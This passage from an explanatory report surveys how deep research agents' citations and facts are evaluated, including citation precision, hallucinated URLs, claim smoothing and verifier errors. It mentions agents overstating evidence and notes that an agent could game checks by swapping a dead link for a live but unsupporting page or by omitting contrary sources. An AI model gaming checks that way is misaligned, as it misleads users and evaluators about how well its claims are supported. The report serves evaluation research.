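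In a rough comparison with *DeepTRACE*, the products that listed more sources were instead more repetitive. Both teams tested products from August or early September 2025. Perplexity's reports listed 7.7 sources on average and were the least repetitive, with a redundancy score of 3.71 out of 4. OpenAI's listed 18.3 and scored 3.52, while Gemini's listed 33.2 and scored 3.15. This doesn't support the claim, but it is far too weak to refute it, because the comparison covers only three products, the two teams used different questions, and Gemini's reports were also the longest in Fan's sample.

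Conversely, repetition can make the sources look more concentrated, because an agent that repeats a claim will often repeat the citation. Deleting sentence 6 from the Norvale report removes one citation to the brochure and raises the effective number of sources from 2.0 to 2.3. Repetition and concentration would therefore be correlated even if neither affected how the agent wrote. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting each distinct claim once when they measure concentration.

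Repetition may also come from many sources that say the same thing. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) groups agents' retrieved passages by content and compares the groups they used with those they ignored. The used groups were larger for every agent. For Gemini, they averaged 4.0 passages, compared with 2.5 for the ignored groups. The researchers suggest that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance, although widely repeated information may simply be more relevant. An agent that finds the same fact on four pages could easily state it in four sections with four different citations, making the report repetitive even though it doesn't rely on a few sources.

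An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling what the agent reads. For each question, researchers would prepare four packs of material:

| Distinct information | 3 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | All the facts in three long documents | The same facts spread over 20 short ones |
| Little | A few facts, restated within three long documents | The same few facts, restated across 20 short ones |

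All four packs would have the same total length. The agent would write several reports from each, with the same outline and word limit, and the researchers would count the share of claims that repeat an earlier one. If Fan and colleagues are right that having few sources causes repetition, the three-document packs should produce more repetition, even when they contain plenty of information. If repetition increases only when the packs contain little information, the lack of information is the cause. In that case, requiring an agent to cite more sources wouldn't help, because it could cite pages that repeat one another.

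## Whether the cited pages support the claims

A report could draw on twenty independent sources and misrepresent all of them. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare its claims with the cited pages. Several research teams have automated this check, but their 2025 results for the same product differ by as much as 34 percentage points, partly because the teams treat partial support differently.

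### Ways a citation can fail

A report may cite a web address that does not exist. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had equipped with search tools. The model wrote that an image-processing system could estimate the number of passengers on a bus, and it cited a plausible-looking link to a paper on the academic site ResearchGate, but the address did not exist.

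A working link may lead to an unrelated page. This would happen in the Norvale report if sentence 5, on soot, cited the city's page about parking permits.

A cited page may support only part of a claim. In another report that Li and colleagues examined, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al." with a training method that rewards a model when its database query returns the right answer. The cited paper describes a reward scheme for database queries, but Kulkarni isn't one of its authors.

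A claim may also leave out its source's qualifications. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report on federated distillation, a way for institutions to train a model together without pooling their data. According to the report, the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions having different kinds of data, while strictly preserving privacy. According to the sources, the method reduces that problem and the privacy risk, but performance still falls as the data become more different, and privacy attacks remain possible.

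A program can find most dead links by requesting each URL. Finding the other failures requires a judge that reads the page, and the judge may need to read several pages to notice a missing qualification.

### How the check works

FACT, the method that Du and colleagues use alongside RACE, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the statements in the report with the address cited for each. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same address, it keeps only one.
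2. A web service downloads the text of each page.
3. The model decides whether the text provides enough evidence for the statement, and answers yes or no.
4. A program turns the answers into scores for each report and averages them over all the tasks.

Li and colleagues split the third step in two. Their judge first finds the passage that best supports the statement and then compares the statement with that passage, which leaves a record that a person can inspect.

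Matching statements to the pages they cite is difficult when the links are grouped together. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences, each based on a different page, with all three links at the end. A checker that pairs every sentence with every link gets nine pairs, and the page supports the sentence in only three of them. The paragraph scores 33%, although a reader could verify every sentence in it.

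When Zhu and colleagues ran their agent with different models, its FACT accuracy was 76.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% with GPT-5. They suggest that some of the gap arose because GPT-5 tends to stack citations at the end of a paragraph. They didn't test this, so GPT-5 may simply have made more mistakes.

The score also depends on how finely the extractor divides the text into claims. Suppose a sentence contains three facts and the cited page supports two of them. A strict yes/no judge fails the sentence as a whole, but passes two of the three claims if the extractor splits it.

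A checker can't read every cited page. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited agents with DeepTRACE, roughly 15% of the URLs returned an error because the page was paywalled or unavailable, and they excluded those pages. For example, if 15% of an agent's citations lead to pages the checker can't read and 79% of the rest are accurate, the accuracy of all its citations could be anywhere from 67% to 82%.

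Pages also change, so a claim that was accurate when the agent wrote it may look unsupported a month later. If the agent archives the pages it reads, as Zhu and colleagues' agent does, evaluators can check the claim against the original text. Readers will still see the new version, so it's worth checking both.

### Precision, recall and the number of citations

Two ratios summarise the verdicts:

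$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claims}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims supported by their own citations}}{\text{all claims}}$$

If each of the six sentences in the Norvale report counts as one claim, and every citation is accurate except the one to the trial report, precision and recall are both 5/6, or 83%. If the agent deletes the link to the trial report, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 83%. The report still gives the wrong figure for winter range, but readers can no longer find the error by following the link.

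Neither ratio measures truth, since a page can support a claim and be wrong itself.

FACT's citation accuracy is a form of precision. For task $t$, let $N_{u,t}$ be the number of unique statement–address pairs and $N_{s,t}$ the number that the judge accepts. With $|T|$ tasks, the two scores are

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t N_{s,t}$$

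A report without citations gets an accuracy of 0, so an agent can't get a perfect score by citing nothing, but it can still do well by citing very little. Because the formula averages over tasks, a report with two citations counts as much as one with a hundred. If both of the first report's citations are accurate and half of the second's are, the average accuracy is 75%, although only 52 of the 102 citations are accurate.

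These results are for answers from April and May 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity deep research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini deep research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the systems Du and colleagues tested, but its answers had less than a tenth as many supported statements as the reports from Gemini's agent. Dividing effective citations by accuracy suggests that Gemini's reports had about 137 citations each, 25 of them bad, while Claude's answers had about ten, with fewer than one bad. These figures are approximate because accuracy is an average over tasks. Accuracy doesn't measure how many supported statements a report contains, but counting only effective citations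 leaves out the bad ones, so Gemini's 25 don't lower its count.

Newer FACT results show how little a quality score reveals about citations. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, citation accuracy was 34.7% for LangChain's open-source agent, running GPT-5, and 78.3% for Gemini's 2.5 Pro agent. Yet RACE, which removes the citations before scoring, gave LangChain's agent a slightly higher quality score, 50.6 to 49.7. Stacked citations may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

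DeepTRACE compares every statement with every listed page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define citation accuracy as the share of citations that the judge accepts. "Citation thoroughness", which is easy to confuse with recall, is the number of accepted citations divided by the number of accurate citations the report could have made. In their worked example, four of the seven citations are accurate and the listed pages would allow ten accurate citations, so accuracy is 57% and thoroughness is 40%. If five listed pages support a claim, a reader needs only one link to verify it, but a report that gives one link would score 20% for thoroughness on that claim.

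### What to do with partial support

Fan and colleagues use three levels of support rather than a yes/no decision in DeepResearch-ReportEval, the framework that also contains their redundancy measure. Their judge gives each claim–source pair a support score of 1 if the page fully supports the claim, 0 if it partly supports it and −1 if it doesn't support it. The average support score is the mean over all pairs, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs that score 1.

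If $p_1$, $p_0$ and $p_{-1}$ are the shares of pairs with each score, then

$$\text{average support} = p_1 - p_{-1}, \qquad \text{strong support rate} = p_1$$

Subtracting the average from the strong support rate therefore gives the share of unsupported pairs, and the rest are partly supported. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation, so rounding may have shifted them by about a point. The reports date from August and early September 2025, and GPT-4o was the judge.

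| Agent | Average support | Strong support rate | Unsupported | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 0.71 | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 0.69 | 14% | 17% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.56 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 0.55 | 9% | 36% |

OpenAI's agent had the highest shares of both fully supported and unsupported pairs, and Gemini's had the lowest shares of both. OpenAI's strong support rate is much higher than Gemini's, but their averages are almost equal because Gemini's many partly supported pairs count as 0, while OpenAI's unsupported pairs count as −1.

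Which agent is safer depends on what partial support means in practice. Under the prompt, a page partially supports a claim if it is ambiguous or has some relevant information but not enough to confirm the claim. Such a citation might be nearly useless to a lawyer but acceptable to someone getting an overview. A page gets the lowest score, −1, whether it never mentions the claim or contradicts it, as the Norvale trial report does.

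A yes/no judge has to put partial support on one side or the other. If it rejected every partly supported pair in these reports, Gemini's accuracy would be 55%, and if it accepted them all, 91%. For Perplexity the range is 56% to 86%, but for OpenAI it is only 71% to 78%. Other 2025 studies show a similar pattern, with much more disagreement about Gemini and Perplexity than about OpenAI:

| Method and date of reports (2025) | Judge | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
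|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT, April–May | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 81% | 90% |
| ReportBench, July | GPT-4o | 79% | 73% | – |
| DeepTRACE, August | GPT-5 | 79% | 50% | 58% |
| ReportEval (strong support), August–September | GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 56% |

Whether partial support is treated leniently or strictly could explain much of this difference. It can't explain all of it, because FACT's 90% for Perplexity is higher than even the lenient figure. The studies also used different questions and versions of the products.

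DeepTRACE used 303 questions, some on debated topics and others from experts. Citation accuracy was 72% for You.com's deep research mode, 62% for Copilot Think Deeper, 58% for Perplexity and 39% for You.com's ARI. Perplexity's score seems to conflict with another finding from the same audit, that almost none of its relevant statements were supported by any listed page. Its reports averaged about six citations, so three or four per report should have been accurate. Both figures could be right if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

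A judge's leniency toward bad citations affects the measured accuracy more than its occasional mistakes do. When Du and colleagues compared FACT's judge with people on 100 pairs, it accepted 96% of the good citations and 8% of the bad ones. If 60% of a report's citations are good, a judge with those rates would measure an accuracy of 61%. If it accepted half of the bad citations instead, it would measure 78%.

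### Invented and dead addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited pages exist. The researchers requested all 23,269 addresses cited in existing answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks from ten models and agents. If an address returned an error or failed to connect, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed an address with no archived copy as hallucinated and one with a copy as stale, meaning the page had existed but was now gone. They didn't count pages that refused access, because many websites block automated visitors.

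| System | Addresses per task | Not working | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight models with web search | 3.0–24.3 | 5.4–8.8% | 3.0–8.8% | 0–5.2% |

At these rates, a report from Gemini's agent contained about 15 addresses that probably never existed, and one from OpenAI's agent contained one or two.

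Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary web search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%, but their results don't show this for deep research agents in general. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses in the deep research group, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary search.

The claim that the reported hallucination rates are lower bounds is doubtful, because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page. If a real page disappeared before the archive copied it, the method would count its address as invented.

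In a second test, the researchers asked three newer models questions in 32 fields and collected 168,021 web addresses. The share that didn't work was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a missing source may matter most.

Dead links are easier to fix than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that checks whether URLs work and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of non-working URLs fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of URLs, though most of a sample of these were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing URLs that the tool had already rejected.

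The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three checks: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the facts. They gave 14 models a web search agent and tested them on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. These are five of the results from May 2026:

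| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For GPT-5.4, nearly half of the checks found a relevant page that didn't support the claim. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably be reassured. Checking only whether the links work and the pages are on topic would therefore give a very misleading picture of these reports.

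However, the method may exaggerate the problem. A program extracts the citations from the report's formatting and treats a link at the end of a passage as the citation for all the preceding sentences without their own link. Some of those sentences may be the agent's own reasoning or may be based on a source cited earlier. The judge also fails a claim when unsure, so partial support usually counts as failure. A model that cites once per paragraph could score much lower than one that cites after every sentence, even if both used their sources equally well.

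Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could search or open pages. As the limit rose from 2 to 10 to 150 tool calls, GPT-5.4's factual support fell from 78.6% to 45.9% to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 80.0% to 74.4% to 57.9%. Links kept working and the cited pages stayed relevant at every limit.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model confuses facts from the many pages it has read. The extraction rule could also explain it. If more searching led to longer passages with links at the end, the program would have attached each link to more sentences. Checking a sample of the failed citations by hand would help distinguish between the two explanations.

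### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A claim can pass a citation check and still mislead readers. Suppose a report discusses three studies that find a drug works in young adults and two that find no effect in older people. If the report says "the drug works" and cites only the first three, a judge may accept every citation.

Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence that support at least part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

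To measure smoothing, a language model extracts the report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches them for exceptions, limits and contradictions. The system groups the evidence by topic so that a judge can compare findings on the same point. The judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Smoothing counts as material at a score of 3 or more and as severe at 4 or more.

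The October 2026 study tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These results are from the largest set, with 404 to 445 claims per system:

| System | Material or severe smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
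| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini deep research | 93% | 35% |

Even the best system overstated about a quarter of its main conclusions. The exact shares depend on a difficult judgement, and one human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a claim. But the gap between Gemini and the other systems is probably too large for this disagreement to explain.

Gemini's reports also cited two to five times as many documents as Sol's and Luna's, which gave the second agent more places to find an exception. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. Within a single system, though, the number of documents made almost no difference, so it probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's result.

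A more serious limitation is that the method looks for exceptions only in documents the report cites. If an agent cites the three favourable drug studies and leaves out the other two, its conclusion may look well supported and its score could improve.

Part of the problem may be that agents don't open most of their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which usually show a short extract that may include a study's main finding but not the conditions attached to it.

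Singha Roy and colleagues tested this on 61 questions. They gave each model the full text of the documents it had originally cited, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims with material or severe smoothing.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
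| Both | 12% | 25% |

Combining the full documents with the instructions removed more than half of the smoothing in both models without shortening the reports. In one original report, on how an AI model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, the agent wrote that protection for old knowledge should never be permanent, even though its sources included permanent methods that worked. With the full documents and the instructions, it listed both kinds of method, and the claim's score improved from 4 to 1.

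## Uncited claims and cited claims that are false

A citation check measures citation support (whether the cited page states or implies the claim), not factual correctness (whether the claim is true).

### Four combinations

Suppose the city of Norvale tests an electric bus and finds that it costs 80% as much to run as a diesel bus, not 50% as the brochure promised. Suppose also that the report gives the correct length of the city's longest route but cites a page about parking permits.

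| Claim | Cited page | Supported | True | Citation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel buses cause a third of the soot on the main street | City air survey | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Electric buses cost half as much to run | Bus maker's brochure | Yes | No | Pass |
| The longest route is 40 kilometres | Parking permits page | No | Yes | Fail |
| Cold weather cut the range by only 5% | Trial report, which gives 30% | No | No | Fail |

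The check passes both the false claim about running costs and the true one about soot, and it fails both the correct route length and the wrong figure for winter range. If the route length had no link, FACT would not check it, because FACT lists only statements that have links.

### Tracing a claim to an earlier citation

Writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. To check the later sentences too, Han and colleagues use a language model to split the whole report into claims and sort them into six types.

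| Type | Where the support is | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | Yes |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or section | Yes |
| C | A citation in an earlier paragraph or section | Yes |
| D | None needed, because the claim summarises the report itself | No |
| E | None needed, because the claim is common knowledge or the writer's own finding | No |
| F | Needed, but the report gives none | No |

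For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and borrows their citations. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations in sentence $s$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences that $s_i$ depends on, the pages to check are

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{s_k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that some solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductors, and a later paragraph predicts that solar farms will need less land. Neither of these claims has its own citation, so the checker compares both with the laboratory source. They pass only if that source supports them, and a paper on laboratory efficiency may well not mention land. The report also claims that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. That claim has no source anywhere,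 so it is type F and the checker skips it.

Only 62.5% of the type A, B and C claims had their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing raises the share the checker can examine to about 91%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because they tested tracing on 131 claims that the model had already sorted correctly. The model's F1 score for sorting claims into the six types was only about 68 out of 100.

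Tracing found 74% of the right citations, and 71% of the citations it picked were right. Han and colleagues also tried taking every citation near the claim. Their widest window found 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of those it picked were right. They prefer tracing because it balances finding the right citations with avoiding wrong ones. The wider window might still give better verdicts, because a missing source can make a supported claim look unsupported, while an irrelevant page mostly adds more text to check.

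### What DEER found

DEER scores five qualities of the report and two aspects of its sources. The information integrity score combines claim support with other measures, including reference diversity. The results are for systems based on 2025 models, with GPT-5.2 judging the report and GPT-5-mini checking the sources.

| System | Analytical soundness | Structural coherence | Information integrity |
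|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no web search | 6.21 | 7.20 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.05 | 7.13 | 5.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 5.14 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| OpenAI deep research | 5.33 | 6.49 | 6.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 5.56 | 6.53 | 5.90 |

GPT-5.2 without web search scored highest of all 16 systems on four of the five report qualities, so someone who looked only at those scores would have chosen a system that couldn't look anything up.

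The name "claim factuality", used for one part of information integrity, is misleading because the score measures citation support. It is the share of type A, B and C claims that the report's own sources support. Suppose a report has 100 claims, of which 60 are types A to C, 20 are types D and E, and 20 are type F. If the sources support 48 of the 60, claim factuality is 80%, even if all 20 type F claims are false. A separate score, evidence coverage, would be 60%, which shows that many claims have no source to check but doesn't show whether they are true.

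The checker also seems too strict. Two people labelled 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. With the settings Han and colleagues chose, the checker judged 67 of these 87 claims correctly (77.0%), whereas calling every claim supported would have given 94%. Only five claims were unsupported, so at least 15 of the checker's 20 mistakes must have been failures to recognise supported claims. Systems may therefore have cited their sources somewhat more accurately than their scores suggest. The checker did better on a second set that included claims altered to be false, with 88.5% accuracy.

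### Giving the evaluator a search engine

An evaluator has to look beyond the report's own sources to find out whether a claim is true. Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it evaluates, including the ability to search for evidence, check it and reason about it. They call this capability parity and built DREAM around it.

In the first of DREAM's two phases, an agent researches the question independently of any report, using web search and access to research papers and code. It then writes the checklist of key facts and the plans for checking the report's reasoning. The protocol also includes four measures that apply to every question: writing quality, factuality, citation integrity and the authority of the cited websites.

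In the second phase, DREAM assigns each measure to the simplest evaluator that can handle it. An ordinary LLM judge scores the writing and the checklist. An agent with search tools follows the plans for checking the reasoning, and fixed sequences of steps check facts and citations.

Search clearly helped with the first phase. Human annotators rated how easy each checklist item was to verify, from 0 to 1. Items averaged 0.73 when a language model wrote them in one step, 0.75 when an agent wrote them without search, and 0.91 when the agent had search.

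The factuality measure starts with the 30 most important claims in the report. For each one, a model writes neutral search queries. If the claim is that inflation fell to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, since a search for "inflation fell to 2%" would favour pages that agree. It then collects supporting and opposing passages separately, and a judge labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If $N_s$, $N_p$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of claims with the first three labels, the score is

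$$F = \frac{N_s + 0.5\,N_p}{N_s + N_p + N_c}$$

The score excludes unverifiable claims, so a report with 10 supported claims and 20 that nobody can verify would score 100%. Evaluators should always report the number of unverifiable claims alongside the score.

### Replacing true claims with false ones

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this measure with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim, and every claim had a link to a page that supported it. For example, one false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern oils have made obsolete. The researchers gave batches of 15 claims to FACT and DREAM, and gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones.

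FACT's citation accuracy stayed close to 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

FACT's result shows what a citation check measures, but it was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose pages that supported the false claims. DREAM could have failed, so its result is more informative, though the test was small and fairly easy. It used 15 claims, so each one accounts for 6.7 percentage points. Many of them were famous myths, such as a flat Earth and staged moon landings. Plenty of websites debunk these, and the judge's training data probably did too. An agent is more likely to get a small company's growth rate wrong, and there may be only one or two pages to check it against. The researchers also wrote the claims and fed them in directly, so the test didn't include finding claims in a long report.

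In some of the pairs, the false claim didn't contradict the true one. The false claim about cryptocurrency was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and the true one was that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of total cryptocurrency transaction volume. The first concerns the number of transactions in one currency and the second concerns the value of transactions in all cryptocurrencies, so they could both be correct for some period.

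Results for three open-source agents give better evidence that citation support and factual correctness can differ in real reports. The 2026 scores cover the 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Citation integrity is high only if a report cites sources for most of its claims and those sources support them.

| Agent | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
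| LangChain Open Deep Research | 14.4 | 46.0 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 2.5 | 57.6 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 0.0 | 58.6 |

Tongyi's reports contained no citations but had the highest factuality score, while LangChain's had the best citation integrity and the lowest factuality. The factuality ranking stayed the same with two other judge models. Three agents are too few to suggest that citing sources makes reports less accurate, but the results show that a citation score can't replace a factuality score. Tongyi's reports would still be a poor choice for someone who needs to check the facts, because they give no sources.

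### Unsupported claims that are true

*AgenticFinBench* (November 2026) tests 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 230 financial questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash audits the answers, checking separately whether each claim is grounded and whether it is true. A claim is "grounded" if search results, retrieved text or calculations in the trace support it. The model's own reasoning doesn't count as support.

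Many ungrounded claims turned out to be true. These two combinations had the lowest and highest shares:

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims, as a share of all claims | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| Ungrounded claims that were true | 43% | 91% |
| Ungrounded claims that were false | 18% | 0.2% |
| Ungrounded claims that remained unresolved | 40% | 8% |

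Even for DeepSeek, fewer than one in five ungrounded claims were demonstrably false. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-6 Astra on grounding alone would also have been misleading. DeepSeek had a much smaller share of ungrounded claims, but 41.7% of its answers contained at least one false ungrounded claim, compared with 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of this gap is because DeepSeek's answers contained about four times as many claims.

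Many ungrounded claims are things a model can get right without looking them up. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand, though nothing it had retrieved defined the term. By contrast, Kimi K3 wrote that shares in Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

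A claim can also appear ungrounded because the trace is incomplete. Only a partial trace was available for Seed-2.1-pro, and the auditor found support in it for less than 1% of the model's claims, but verified 71% of all the model's claims as true.

The auditor also found 231 grounded claims that were false, compared with about 1,270 ungrounded ones. In one answer, DeepSeek reported that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. It had taken this from someone's reading notes on *The Intelligent Investor*, but the book gives about 2.5% for the period and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. The auditor probably missed more such errors, because it could reuse evidence from the trace to judge whether a grounded claim was true. If the retrieved page was wrong but looked reliable, the auditor might not have looked further.

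Grounding isn't quite the same as citation support either, because an agent may retrieve a page that supports a claim and then link to a different page.

### When the verifier is wrong

An evaluator that searches can find the wrong passage or misread the right one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined every claim that a medical verifier had refuted in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and GPT-4.1-mini compare each claim with five passages retrieved from European heart guidelines. They ran this process three times with each of four retrieval methods.

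| Result of the audit | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Anyone who had trusted the verifier would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were.

The verifier did much better on the claims it accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 of them without knowing any model's verdict, and Masimov and colleagues used the results to estimate that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. This means the verifier wrongly refuted about 1.7% of the correct claims. Correct claims so outnumbered false ones that even this low rate produced nearly as many false alarms as real detections. The same problem could affect any checker of mostly accurate reports.

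Even a low error rate of 3.2% among the accepted claims amounts to about 450 missed errors, more than the 284 the verifier caught, though the uncertainty is large (95 to 963).

The count of 235 verifier errors may be too high. The doctor confirmed the claims labelled as real hallucinations, but apparently not those labelled as verifier errors. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, also refuted 113 of the 235 claims, so either both models made the same mistake or some of the audit labels are wrong. The verifier was a small, older model that read only guideline passages, so its error rate may not apply to a current agent that searches the web.

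Verifier errors do more harm when a system acts on them. In this study, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the verifier refuted, sometimes turning correct statements into false ones. These corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers.

Disagreement between models can help people decide which claims to check. Among the accepted claims in the doctor's sample, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Repeating the check also catches more hallucinations. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations in the audit, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

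### Correcting the answer key

Experts make mistakes when they check claims, though researchers usually test a verifier against expert labels. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, most of them real sentences altered to contain an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

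The test set has 143 hidden claims, of which 120 contain planted errors. The specialists' score of 60.8% means 87 correct answers, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors, or 53% to 73%.

Huang and colleagues therefore let the labels be corrected. When a verifier's verdict differs from a label, the verifier submits the verdict with evidence and an explanation. An auditor compares this with the label's existing explanation and changes the label only if the new case is stronger. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels, so it doesn't lose points for a correct verdict when the original label was wrong.

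After three rounds of auditing increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. When an agent disagreed with them, the specialists usually corrected their wrong labels (22.4% of cases, compared with 5.6% in which the wrong label stayed) and kept their right ones (13.3%, compared with 2.8% in which they changed a right label), rather than simply deferring to the agent.

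Apart from the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, meaning the wider literature contradicted them or was inconclusive. The researchers selected important and risky claims, so this isn't an error rate for whole reports.

Huang and colleagues also built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and queries each one in detail. With GPT-4.1 it was 83.4% accurate on the benchmark. The best of the older methods, which mostly judge short search extracts, reached 58.5%, and the best general research agent reached 69.1%. But DeepFact-Eval had an advantage, because two of the three rounds of corrections used its arguments, and labels that specialists changed in response would naturally agree with it. Huang and colleagues recognise that a benchmark can drift towards the tendencies of the verifiers used to revise it,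 and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

### What it costs

Checking a report's own sources is cheap. DEER's full evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, and its claim-verification step costs $0.95 per thousand claims. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces this to $21 per report but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

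Spending more on search doesn't always improve accuracy. With a larger search budget, GPT Researcher, a general research agent, cost 28 cents per claim instead of 18, while its accuracy went from 69.1% to 68.3%.

Human labelling also takes a lot of time. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in DeepFact's benchmark. The initial labelling of the test set took 65.5% of the expert time, and three rounds of auditing and correction took the rest.

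Checking all the citations first and searching the web only for claims that fail would save money, but it would miss every false claim that its cited page supports, such as the brochure's figure for running costs. Searching the web to check a random sample of the claims that pass would at least give an estimate of how many are false.

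## Which step of the agent causes a defect

Sentence 4 of the Norvale report gives a much smaller winter loss of range than the trial report it cites. The search tool may have summarised the trial wrongly, a researcher may have copied the wrong figure into its notes, or the writer may have misread a correct note. The finished sentence gets the same score in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix a different component in each.

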